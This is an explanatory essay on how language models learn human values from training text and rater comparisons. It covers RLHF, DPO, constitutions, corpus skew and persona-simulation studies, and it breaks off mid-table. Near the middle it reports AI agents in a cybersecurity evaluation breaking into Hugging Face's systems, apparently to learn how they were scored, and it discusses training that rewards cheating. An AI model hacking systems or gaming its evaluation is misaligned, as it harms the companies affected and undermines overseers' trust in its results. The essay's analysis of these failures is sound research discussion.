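# The limits of learning human values from text and from small panels of raters

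## How a language model picks up values from text and from raters

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of writing, to predict how a text continues. Companies turn such programs into assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, which the public consults on medicine, religion, politics and family quarrels. These assistants have to behave in some way on questions where people's values differ. Researchers use the term value alignment for making that behaviour match what people want or think right. The information about people's values used for this comes mostly from the text the model learned from and from the judgements of raters, people who compare a model's answers, usually for pay.

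### From raw text to a trained assistant

Training begins with pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed more likely. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, reports more than ten trillion tokens of training text for the company's model Claude Opus 5. The sources include public web archives, the company's own web crawler, licensed collections, printed works and text generated by other models.

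During pretraining, a language model picks up values because they help it predict text, without anyone telling it which sentences are admirable. To continue an argument between a butcher and a vegetarian, for example, it needs some idea of what each would say next. The resulting base model can continue as either speaker and has no settled voice of its own.

Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model answers. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the base model on sample questions and answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing it. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the language model against that reward model.

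Suppose a user writes that a friend wants an opinion on his business plan, and that the plan looks doomed. The model produces answer A, which advises telling the friend plainly, and answer B, which advises encouragement and a few gentle questions. A rater reads both and picks one. The format varies by developer. Raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked between four and nine answers at a time, while Meta's raters for Llama 2 chose between two and recorded how much better the chosen answer was.

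No company can pay people to judge every answer the model will ever give, so it trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model gives each answer x a single score, r(x). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. If the rater picks A, the training penalty (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice) is 0.31. If the rater picks B, the penalty is 1.31, and training pulls the scores closer together. Over many similar pairs, the gap settles at the value that matches how often raters choose A, which is zero if they split evenly and about 2.2 if they choose A nine times in ten. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing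 because the formula uses only the gap. A gap of 1 is also ambiguous, since it can result from raters who each pick A about 73 per cent of the time or from a 73 per cent majority who always pick A and a minority who always pick B.

In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process drifts towards odd text that earns high scores without being good, because the reward model only imitates human judgement. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the quantity to maximise becomes

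r(x) − β × log(p_new(x) / p_start(x))

where p_start(x) and p_new(x) are the probabilities of answer x before and after this training, and β sets the strength of the leash. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer twenty times as likely as before, the penalty is about 0.3 points.

At the mathematical optimum, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(r(x)/β), so ratings reweight what the starting model could already write. If β is 0.1 and two answers start out equally likely, a one-point gap in r(x) makes the higher-rated answer about 22,000 times as likely as the other. A 73 per cent majority among raters, which corresponds to a one-point gap, can therefore become near unanimity in the model, though real training runs stop short of the optimum.

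Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula with β × log(p_new(x) / p_start(x)) and adjusts the language model until the formula predicts the raters' choices. Since the data are the same, nearly every question about who the raters are also applies to DPO, as Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

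### What a rating stands in for

People who write about this process often use "value", "preference", "opinion" and "rating" interchangeably. A value is a lasting idea of what is good or proper, such as honesty. A preference is a person's ranking of the options they face, shown in what they choose. An opinion is a position on a particular question, of the kind surveys record. A rating is one judgement of one answer, made on one occasion under one set of instructions.

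Suppose a nurse values honesty. In a survey, she agrees that doctors should always tell patients about a terminal diagnosis, but when the patient is her own father, she would rather wait until after his birthday. As a rater, she compares two answers about breaking bad news and picks the less frank one because the other gets a drug's name wrong. Her rating is sincere and useful, but it reflects the drug error, and the reward model receives only her choice, not her reason.

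RLHF needs some assumption that links people's choices to what they care about. Casper and colleagues trace it to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that an observer can learn a person's goals from their behaviour. The nurse's case does not refute this, because accidents like the drug name should average out over enough varied comparisons. The result would still be a summary of preferences between chatbot answers, and alignment researchers have mostly not asked whether that amounts to a picture of someone's values.

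Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured that neglect in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review led from Google Research. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite any of four influential papers on training with human feedback, and kept the 94 that dealt substantially with value alignment. Two team members read each paper against a list of questions. They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences in place of values, and only 9 per cent based values on principles. About 90 per cent still treated values as measurable, and 91 per cent named no particular group of people whose values the system should follow.

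These figures have two weaknesses. All four starting papers belong to the human-feedback tradition, so the papers citing them were likely to lean on preferences. The coding was also less reliable than Smart and colleagues suggest. They report average agreement between readers of around 85 per cent, but the figures in their table average about 70. On whether a paper defines value, the readers agreed 75 per cent of the time, only modestly more often than chance would produce. Agreement was better on preferences against principles (86 per cent) and on whether a paper states whose values it means (80 per cent). The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the margins are wide enough that the main finding probably holds, which is that this literature optimises for preferences, with little discussion of values or whose they are.

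### AI feedback and written constitutions

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, and they leave the standard implicit in thousands of separate choices. AI feedback addresses both problems by having a developer write down principles and a model apply them in the rater's place. In one version, the model reads two answers and picks the one that better fits the principles. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the public documentation from five large developers, describes another version, in which the model is given the principles and writes an answer, and training contrasts it with an answer written without them. Training then uses these comparisons in the same way as human ones. Anthropic, which has trained its Claude models this way since 2023, named the method Constitutional AI and calls the written principles the constitution. OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is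 the Model Spec.

Anthropic's current constitution, from January 2026, is a long explanatory document that replaced a list of separate principles. Anthropic says Claude uses it to generate training material: conversations in which the constitution might matter, responses in line with it, and the kind of response rankings that raters used to supply.

Models have not replaced human raters at Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes post-training aimed at the values in the constitution, and also states that the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The statement gives no quantities. Chalkidis found much the same statement in the documentation for Claude 3 and Claude 4, so the wording is partly carried over from earlier documentation. Anthropic's training-data summary lists preference data, thumbs-up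 and thumbs-down feedback from users, and synthetic data, but does not separate the preferences that people supplied from those that models supplied.

OpenAI's practice is less clear. It introduced the Model Spec partly as guidance for the human labellers who produce RLHF data, according to RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning*. By September 2026, it was describing GPT-6 Astra as its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Supervising might mean grading answers or watching a training run for faults, so it is unclear how much rating people still do.

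Chalkidis covers Google, Meta and Alibaba up to August 2025. Meta collected about 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. A year later it said that models had generated most of Llama 3's training data, though annotators still ranked and edited answers. For Llama 4 it mentioned a mixture of synthetic data and human data from vendors. Alibaba had people rank answers for Qwen 2, then used a reward model to choose the best and worst answers in a later round. Google described human raters for its first Gemini models and disclosed little afterwards. Chalkidis concludes that companies have come to rely more on model-generated data and disclose less about raters. That trend is fairly clear, but the proportion of human to model-generated data is not public for any of these companies.

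Even a complete switch to AI feedback would leave plenty of human judgement in the process. People choose and filter the text, and people write the constitution. At OpenAI, the writers are mainly staff. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that dozens of employees have contributed text, that a broad set of internal stakeholders approves changes, and that public feedback has prompted many revisions. OpenAI also argues there that greater intelligence will not make this work unnecessary, because intelligence does not settle which trade-offs to make between values. A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" also leaves the meaning of "harmful" open, so the judging model interprets it using its pretraining and whatever human ratings shaped it earlier. AI feedback thus makes the standard easier to read and dispute, but much of its interpretation still depends on text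 and human ratings.

### The argument against both sources, and the choice of a population

Critics argue that pretraining gives a model a coarse and lopsided picture of human values. It rewards the model for matching what people wrote, so people count in proportion to how much of their writing reached the training set, and convictions that people seldom write down hardly count at all. Post-training, they add, then selects from this picture using a score learned from a small group. InstructGPT had about forty raters, whom OpenAI screened partly for agreement with its own researchers. The reward model extends this group's choices to prompts that none of them saw, and all users get answers from the same resulting model.

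The argument is strong because more data corrects neither fault. More text from the same writers teaches the model the same views more precisely. More comparisons from the same panel reduce random error but not the panel's shared leanings. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but, as Chalkidis notes, published neither the number of raters nor their demographics, so we can't tell how broadly it consulted people. The faults can also compound, because a reward model is usually built from a language model and falls back on associations from text in cases the ratings don't cover.

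The argument's premise about text is open to question. If a base model already holds a detailed picture of many people's values, post-training only has to select the right part of it, and a modest number of ratings might be enough. The inference from who the raters are to how the model behaves is also open to question. Casper and colleagues cite findings that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, but they add that the cause was unclear. They also class the selection of representative raters as a tractable problem, which better practice could address without giving up RLHF. Both the premise and the inference are empirical claims, and the makeup of a panel (mostly young graduates, say) is not enough to prove either.

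Before any of this evidence can help, anyone building such a system has to decide whose values the model should reflect. This target population could be the developer's own staff, the paying users, the citizens of a country where the model operates, or everyone its answers affect. Coyne shows that the choice depends on what the raters are for. If their job is to apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for, the target population is the design team, and the designers may overrule any rating they dislike. If the raters provide evidence of what a community finds offensive, the target population is that community. If they are supposed to have some authority over the model, as a jury or a small legislature would, they have to be drawn from the wider public, either at random or as a representative sample. On plain matters of fact, raters' expertise matters more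 than which population they belong to.

One model can need raters in more than one role. Coyne recommends splitting the rating task into separate dimensions and choosing the raters' role for each. The Model Spec already has a similar layered structure, with a few hard rules that OpenAI fixes and a larger set of defaults that users and developers can change. A developer cannot sensibly claim or deny that a panel is representative without naming the population it is meant to represent, and most of the 94 papers did not name one. A panel of English-speaking graduates in their twenties might match the users of a coding assistant fairly well but the adult population of almost any country badly.

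## What written text records about human values and what it leaves out

A developer that has chosen a target population still has to find out how much of that population's outlook the training text records. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008 and shares them for free. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023, which found that at least 64 per cent were trained on filtered Common Crawl data.

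A model can learn a person's convictions from text only if the person writes them down somewhere the crawler visits and the page passes the developer's filters. The page's influence then depends partly on how many copies of pages with other views are in the data. Attitudes to caring for elderly parents are a useful example because almost everybody holds some view, and the views differ between families, religions and countries. Mona, a hypothetical woman in a small Egyptian town, looks after her father, who has dementia, at home. She believes that any decent child would do the same.

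### Who writes, and in which languages

Mona has little time to write. When she does talk about her father, it is face to face or in a family group chat. Common Crawl omits pages that require a login (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026), so it misses a lot of social media as well as private conversation.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews who writes the sources that developers prize most. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but its editors are disproportionately male and urban, and a small number of them write most of it. Of the ten people mentioned most often in English Wikipedia, seven are US presidents and the only woman is Queen Victoria. OpenWebText, a public recreation of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-2, collects pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. In 2016, 71 per cent of Reddit users were men and 59 per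 cent were aged 18 to 29. The pages come largely from British and American news organisations. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37 per cent of the US population but 17 per cent of newsroom staff.

Text can also describe people who didn't write it. A journalist can interview Mona, and a novelist can imagine her. But because of the skew in who writes, other people usually choose which parts of her life to describe.

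Uneven coverage of languages narrows the record further. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of the world's speakers. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) gives estimates of each language's share of internet users and attributes them to the International Telecommunication Union. Comparing all three shares shows roughly how much of a language's underrepresentation arises because its speakers are not online, and how much because those who are online account for few of the crawled pages.

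| Language | Share of speakers | Share of internet users | Share of Common Crawl pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5% | 25.9% | 42.1% |
| Chinese | 14.3% | 19.4% | 5.6% |
| Arabic | 4.1% | 5.2% | 0.7% |

Chinese and Arabic each have a larger share of internet users than of speakers, so lack of internet access does not explain their shortfall in the crawl. Most of the loss occurs between people being online and having pages in the crawl. Some of it may occur because people write inside apps the crawler cannot enter. Common Crawl's crawler also prioritises addresses near the centre of the web's network of links, which may favour well-connected English sites. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of estimates come from different sources and any count of speakers depends on how it treats second languages, but the sevenfold gap for Arabic is too large for these problems to explain.

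It is less clear whether the crawl over-represents English compared with the web. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put English at 49.5 per cent of websites in August 2026, which would make the crawl slightly less English than the web. But a website can have versions in several languages, and *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, a group that studies languages online, estimates an average of 1.6 per site. If each English site has one English version, English accounts for only about 31 per cent of all versions, and the crawl over-represents it.

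Common Crawl acknowledges that it underrepresents languages other than English and asks their speakers to suggest web addresses. Vaughan, one of its engineers, reported that 67 people had contributed more than 4,700. Each address can lead the crawler to others, but a single crawl typically holds more than two billion pages. Collections built specifically from non-English text also underrepresent some languages. According to *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, the FineWeb-2 collection holds about 63 million documents in Czech and 58 million in Standard Arabic, which has many times more readers.

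### What quality filters discard

A raw web crawl is full of boilerplate, code, pornography and hate speech, so developers filter it. Some filters block listed words and websites. Others are classifiers, small models that score each page for "quality". In 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier for GPT-3 to distinguish a random sample of Common Crawl from books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit. A page scored well if it resembled those three sources.

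Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description, and their version sorted 91.7 per cent of test documents correctly. They then ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, which they could match to census data about each school's area.

Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by about 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5.

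Location had less effect on the score. A rise of only 1 point was associated with a 14-percentage-point increase in the urban share of a county's population, a 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees, or a doubling of house prices. The same places often have all of these advantages, so the effects add up, but together with other features of the schools they explained only 14 per cent of the variation. Gururangan and colleagues put most weight on the filter's bias towards wealthy, educated and urban areas. For a record of human values, its bias against personal and domestic writing looks at least as damaging.

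High scores did not mean quality in other senses either. The filter gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores. Its scores for essays from an English exam for foreign students depended far more on the exam question than on the grade. Essays about advertising scored much higher than essays about travelling in a group, which tend to draw on personal experience. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than both prize-winning prose and amateur fan fiction.

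The school newspapers are an odd sample, written by American teenagers at schools that all used one website template, and later filters define quality in other ways, so the exact figures may not carry over. But strict selection has continued. For Apertus, developers kept only the top-scoring 10 or 33 per cent of FineWeb-2 documents in twenty large languages, including Arabic, and sampled documents in the other languages at random. If Mona published a short account of washing her father, a filter like GPT-3's would give it a lower score because it is short and in the first person, while a long report on pension politics would probably pass.

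The builders of C4, a widely used cleaned version of Common Crawl, removed pages using blocked websites and dictionaries of toxic words (*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, 2026). Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such word lists disproportionately remove writing by and about minority groups. Removing hateful forums makes sense for an assistant that talks to the public, but contempt and resentment also reflect people's values, so a cleaned corpus makes people look somewhat nicer than they are.

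### How the losses multiply

Pretraining scores a model on every token, so a page that appears five times counts about five times as much as one that appears once. *Reflections and New Directions* reports that over half the documents in several popular training collections have at least one duplicate. A website that supplies many documents also counts for more, even if none of them are exact copies. In OpenWebText, 1 per cent of websites supply 75 per cent of the documents.

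The weight of a view in the final corpus is, roughly,

people who hold it × pages each writes × share the crawler reaches × share the filters keep × copies of each page

In this invented example, 7,000 adults think children should look after ageing parents at home, and 3,000 think professional care is just as good. The first group writes one page for every twenty people, and the second writes one for every ten. The crawler reaches 40 per cent of the first group's pages and 60 per cent of the second's. The filters then keep 30 per cent of the first group's crawled pages and 40 per cent of the second's. Each remaining page appears an average of 1.5 times for the first group and twice for the second.

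| Stage | Care at home | Professional care | Share for care at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7,000 | 3,000 | 70% |
| Pages written | 350 | 300 | 54% |
| Pages crawled | 140 | 180 | 44% |
| Pages kept | 42 | 72 | 37% |
| Pages counting copies | 63 | 144 | 30% |

No stage favours professional care by more than two to one, yet together the stages turn a 70 per cent majority into a 30 per cent minority. Real losses could run in the opposite direction if, for instance, sermons on duty to one's parents are plentiful and widely copied. A list of who is missing from the corpus is not enough to establish the direction, so researchers have to check it for each value.

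Even when only a minority of the text expresses Mona's view, the model can still give that view if the preceding text makes clear that someone like Mona is speaking. The 30 per cent matters most when nothing in the context indicates whose view to give. Having very little text by people in Mona's position does more lasting harm, because the model may then know their views only in outline. Researchers can test this directly by asking models to answer as members of particular groups.

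Developers can repair some of these losses by removing duplicates, giving small languages more weight, commissioning missing material and publishing their filtering rules. But removing duplicates will not catch fifty websites that reword the same advice. Gururangan and colleagues recommend collecting writing by under-represented people and documenting how text is selected. They also suggest giving up the idea of a general-purpose corpus, since no selection of text is neutral.

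### What people do not write down

A larger Arabic corpus would contain more of what people like Mona say, but still not what they keep to themselves. Mona tells her neighbours that looking after her father is an honour. But she has begun to leave him alone for whole afternoons, and she resents her brother, who does nothing. If she had a month's rest and time to think, she might decide that a good nursing home would have been kinder to both her and her father. Her statement, conduct, feelings and considered judgement are all evidence of her values, and public text is most likely to contain the statement.

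People also write for an audience, with reputations to protect, and they seldom mention the compromises they make. Anonymous writing is franker, but some of it is behind logins, and filters remove some of the rest. Diaries, memoirs and court records do preserve conduct and second thoughts, so the gap between the values people express in writing and the ones they live by is a matter of degree. How wide it is for any given value is an empirical question, but critics mostly argue from principle.

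Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that people form values such as empathy, trust and reciprocity by taking part in relationships, whereas a model only observes other people's conversations. They propose using existing language models to rewrite the training text as the first-person experience of a single character, who reads books and talks with a teacher or a grandfather. This might give a model a steadier character, but it cannot recover information about people that the original text leaves out, such as resentment that nobody wrote down. The rewriting models learned from the same kind of text, so they can only guess at what is missing.

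In a related argument from 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller held that many human values are bodily and that people rarely put them into words. Someone who values sleep, familiar smells or freedom from pain may never say so, and may only notice these values when something goes wrong. The argument is strongest for people who cannot write. Mona's father can no longer explain what he wants, but he stiffens when a stranger washes him and calms down when his daughter does. His reactions are good evidence of what he values, but a web crawler collecting text will not find them.

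But nurses, novelists and relatives describe such reactions, so a model can learn from text that people with dementia often find unfamiliar carers distressing. It cannot learn this man's reactions unless somebody records them. The bodily argument therefore shows that text is a poor source on individuals, especially silent ones, but it is weaker evidence that text lacks general information about bodily values.

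Miller also argued that people's values conflict. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), he observes that researchers tend to picture either a single user or all of humanity and neglect the groups in between. One of his examples is a household robot that serves two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. Another is a system that advises a platoon, in which the lieutenant, sergeants and ordinary soldiers run different risks and want different things, while nearby civilians have interests that may go unrepresented. He adds that evolutionary biology predicts such conflicts, since even close relatives' interests only partly overlap.

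Conflict between people's wishes is a serious difficulty for anyone who speaks of aligning a model with "human values", but text does not cause it. Even a perfect record of what all five members of a household want would not resolve their conflict, because somebody would still have to choose whose wishes count and how to combine them.

One reader replied to Miller that some improvements to the world would please nearly everyone, such as curing a person of cancer. Miller answered that agreement is rarer than it looks, and that many people object even to research on extending life. Another reader proposed that a model could work out a default set of values from the world's constitutions, laws and regulations. Miller thought this worth pursuing. He pointed to research suggesting that most people in most cultures consider murder worse than assault, assault worse than theft, and theft worse than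 voluntary trade. He also said that we should distrust any consensus not already found in existing traditions. If he is right, text records much of what people agree on, since laws and many traditions are written down. But legislators are also a narrow group of authors, and the reader who proposed using laws acknowledged that the Nazis passed laws too.

### The case that text holds enough

Defenders of text as a source of human values point first to its volume and variety. Advice columns show people weighing duties against each other, and judges explain why one claim outweighs another. Reviews, complaints and apologies show what people expect from strangers. Fiction also describes private feelings and high-stakes choices that few readers will ever face. Novels about ageing parents describe guilt, relief, greed and tenderness that surveys would be unlikely to draw out. Many of their plots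 depend on the difference between what a character says and does, so a model that learns to continue them has to keep track of that difference.

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) is the best-known version of this case. It responds to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers had long warned about AI risk and worried, among other things, that nobody could specify human values well enough for a powerful machine to pursue them safely. In a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a man wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. Nate Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. In both stories, the instruction leaves out nearly everything the speaker cares about.

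Barnett distinguishes three things a system might do. It might understand human values without anyone being able to extract that understanding, provide a usable function for evaluating how good or bad any outcome is, or care about good outcomes and act to bring them about. He claims that GPT-4 had come close to the second, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and it would answer about as reliably as an average person. It also tended to do what users meant rather than follow their words literally. He concludes that specifying values was easier than MIRI had expected, but he explicitly does not claim that GPT-4 cared about them.

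Barnett's evidence for this is general experience with GPT-4, not a systematic test. GPT-4 had also been through post-training, so its good judgement does not come from text alone. But raters could have judged only a tiny fraction of the situations it handled sensibly, and post-training mostly changes how likely a model is to write things it could already write, so the breadth of its knowledge must have come largely from pretraining. Barnett's prediction that this ability would become more apparent as models improved also looks sound. Users would now be astonished if an assistant carried out a request in an obviously harmful way because the request did not forbid it.

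Barnett and Miller can both be right because they have different cases in mind. Almost everyone agrees about the burning building and the flooded room, and an unrepresentative corpus is good enough when all its authors give the same answer. In Miller's household, people disagree, so the phrase "about as reliably as an average person" has no clear meaning until someone specifies which people to average.

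### Knowing values and acting on them

MIRI's researchers replied that they had never doubted that a capable machine would understand people. According to Barnett, they held that the hard part was always getting it to care. He quotes Soares recalling that people had expected an AI to learn about values by reading Wikipedia and observing humans.

The way pretraining works lends this reply some support. A model that predicts Mona's words perfectly gets the same score whether or not it has any tendency to help her father. It also learns to predict what her idle brother says, and what swindlers who prey on the old say, and nothing in pretraining selects Mona's outlook over theirs.

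Defenders answer that knowledge of human values at least makes the rest of the job easier, because a developer can give a short instruction that refers to what the model already knows instead of writing out those values in full. Sceptics point out that "ring a stranger and ask what is good" is also a short instruction, and that it does not make a machine obey the stranger. The comparison is a little unfair, because the stranger would lack the context, and a language model's knowledge sits in the same network that produces its actions. A better objection is that detailed knowledge makes every goal easier to specify, including bad ones. Training then has to favour the good goal over others that would earn the same reward, such as pleasing whoever is grading.

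The distinction gained support in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR (August 2026), in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. Such capable models could very likely have said that breaking into a company's computers is wrong. Training on tasks that reward cheating can produce this gap between what a model can say and what it does. So can the difference in stakes between the everyday cases used in post-training and the situations a model later faces.

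The reply is therefore correct, but it is not a criticism of text. Even a model trained on the best possible corpus might know human values and still behave badly. Safety also may not require an exact picture of human values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that safety depends mainly on a model's willingness to reject dangerous actions, and that its motives for rejecting them need not closely resemble human ones. Yudkowsky, in a passage that Barnett quotes, likewise says that his worry does not depend on matching human values exactly. If they are right, text very probably contains enough information about values for preventing catastrophe, and the unsolved problem is making the model act on it.

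Everyday advice requires more detailed knowledge of people's values, and much of the original criticism still applies here. Suppose a user writes only that his father has dementia and asks whether to move him into a home. A model trained on a wide range of text can produce Mona's answer and the opposite one, with the reasons people give for each. But it has no information about how this father reacts to strangers, or what the son feels but has not said. Any recommendation it makes without asking has to favour somebody's view of what children owe their parents. The relative weight of different views in the corpus biases it towards one of them, and post-training can strengthen or reverse that bias.

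## Testing how finely a model can describe the values of particular people

Critics often call a language model's picture of human values low-resolution. To test this, a researcher can ask a model to answer as a particular group or person, ask the real people the same questions, and compare the answers. The result depends on what the researcher compares, because a model can match a group's average answer but misjudge how much its members disagree, which of them hold which view, and how their answers would change if the question changed slightly.

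### What an average can hide

Suppose 100 people in each of two invented towns rate the statement "Grown children should look after ageing parents at home" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A model then answers 100 times, each time as a different resident. The table shows how many gave each answer and the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average.

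| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Town B | 45 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 45 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Model | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

The model gets the average answer in both towns exactly right. An assistant that relied on it would treat everyone as more or less undecided, which is tolerable in Town A but not in Town B, where no resident gave the middle answer.

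Getting the spread of answers right would not be enough either. If the model produced Town B's answers in the right proportions but assigned them to residents at random, it would match only about 41 of the 100. To do better, it would need information about what separates the two camps. Perhaps people who have nursed a parent favour professional care and the others do not, in which case each resident's age and sex would not help much. Even a model that got every resident right could fail if the statement also included the words "even if the parent would rather not", because many residents would change their answer and the model might not change its predictions to match.

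### Early matches on averages

Argyle, Busby and colleagues ran one of the first large tests in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They turned each respondent's details from the American National Election Studies, a major US survey, into a short first-person backstory that included race, gender, age, ideology, party and churchgoing. OpenAI's GPT-3 then completed a sentence about how that person had voted.

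This design gets round the skew in who writes the training text, because Argyle and colleagues took the mix of people from the survey instead:

P(vote) = Σ P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory)

The model predicts the values of each kind of person, and the survey gives that kind's share of the population. If the predictions are right, it no longer matters how often each kind of person appears in the corpus.

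GPT-3's average estimates were close to the survey results. It estimated the Republican share of the vote at 39.1 per cent in 2012, against 40.4 per cent in the survey, and at 43.2 per cent in 2016, against 47.7. The gap was widest for 2020 (47.2 against 41.2), an election held after GPT-3's training text ended. GPT-3 also matched between 85 and 89 per cent of respondents' reported votes.

Much of that success probably came from the party label in the backstory, which makes a strong partisan's vote easy to guess. GPT-3 matched 97 per cent of votes among strong partisans. Among independents who leaned to neither party, it matched 59 per cent in 2012, 62 per cent in 2016 and 53 per cent in 2020, when tossing a coin would get about 50. Argyle and colleagues rightly point out that political scientists also find these voters hard to predict.

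A model can also predict a group's votes accurately without being able to tell its members apart. In 2012, GPT-3 matched 97 per cent of votes for Black respondents, compared with 82 per cent for white respondents. But Black voters backed Obama so overwhelmingly that guessing "Obama" for all of them would have done about as well. On a measure of correlation that a lopsided vote inflates less easily, GPT-3 scored lower for Black respondents (0.71) than for white respondents (0.87).

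In another experiment, people and GPT-3 each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 evaluators judged the lists. The evaluators could not tell the human lists from GPT-3's, taking 61.7 per cent of the former and 61.2 per cent of the latter for human work. But GPT-3's lists revealed less about the person it was imitating. When evaluators guessed whether a list's author was a Republican, a Democrat or an independent, they were right 60.1 per cent of the time for human lists and 52.8 per cent for GPT-3's.

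Moral judgements seemed to match even more closely. Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, repeated the comparison with 30 of these scenarios and four models, and found correlations between 0.97 and 0.99.

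Reaching these correlations requires little more than telling good acts from bad ones. Sixteen of the 30 scenarios describe plainly good acts, such as rescuing a kitten from a tree, and fourteen describe plainly bad ones, such as executing soldiers who have surrendered. A rater that gave every good act the same high score and every bad act the same low score would also reach a correlation of 0.99 with the human averages that Schröder and colleagues publish. The ratings from one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, correlate with people's at about 0.6 within the bad acts and hardly at all within the good ones. These two figures are rough, because the subsets are small and the model put nearly every act close to one end of the scale.

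### Too little disagreement

GPT-4o-mini's ratings also varied much less than people's. On a scale from −4 to +4, the standard deviation of people's ratings was between 1.0 and 2.4 points for each original scenario. Over ten runs, the model's standard deviation was below 0.3 for every scenario but one. This comparison is not quite fair, because Schröder and colleagues asked the model the same question ten times without asking it to answer as ten different people.

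Researchers usually try to create variety by giving the model identities. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) varied only the surname and the title, such as Mr or Ms. Later work uses fuller descriptions, but the responses often still vary too little. In their review of this literature, Schröder and colleagues describe a study that compared interviews with real podcast creators to interviews with personas generated by ChatGPT. The personas were believable but had few clear-cut opinions. Another study in the review found that models failed to reproduce cultural differences even when the prompt specified a persona.

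The broadest test of how much simulated people vary measures vocabulary rather than values. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) gave 34 models a standard task, naming words that begin with a given letter. Many models produced a plausible average number of words, but no model or combination of models matched the full spread among people. The paper attributes this to simulated people from one model all sharing the same knowledge. Shared knowledge could also narrow the range of their opinions, but a word task can't show whether it does.

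Post-training is another plausible cause, because it can exaggerate a majority view among raters. Argyle and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 that had not been through RLHF, so their results may not be a good indication of how much a modern assistant's answers vary.

Models also have trouble with effects that depend on circumstances. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) cites a comparison covering 156 experiments in psychology and management. Models reproduced main effects, where a change shifts people's answers overall, more reliably than interactions, where the size of the shift depends on something else. They also often exaggerated effects. Suppose a story about neglect in a nursing home makes people in general more favourable to care at home, but has no effect on those who have nursed a parent themselves. A model might reproduce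 or even overstate the general shift but miss the exception.

For a developer, failing to capture disagreement can matter more than getting the average slightly wrong. If a simulated panel's answers vary too little, a contested question looks settled, and nobody consulting the panel would see a reason to ask real people.

### Small changes of wording

Schröder and colleagues suspected that models did well on the familiar scenarios because the wording resembled the training text, so they rewrote each of the 30 scenarios to change its meaning while keeping most of the words, sometimes changing a single letter. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the originals or the revised versions. They warned both the raters and the models that some behaviours would seem bizarre and that the strange words were not mistakes.

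| Original act, with the change | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
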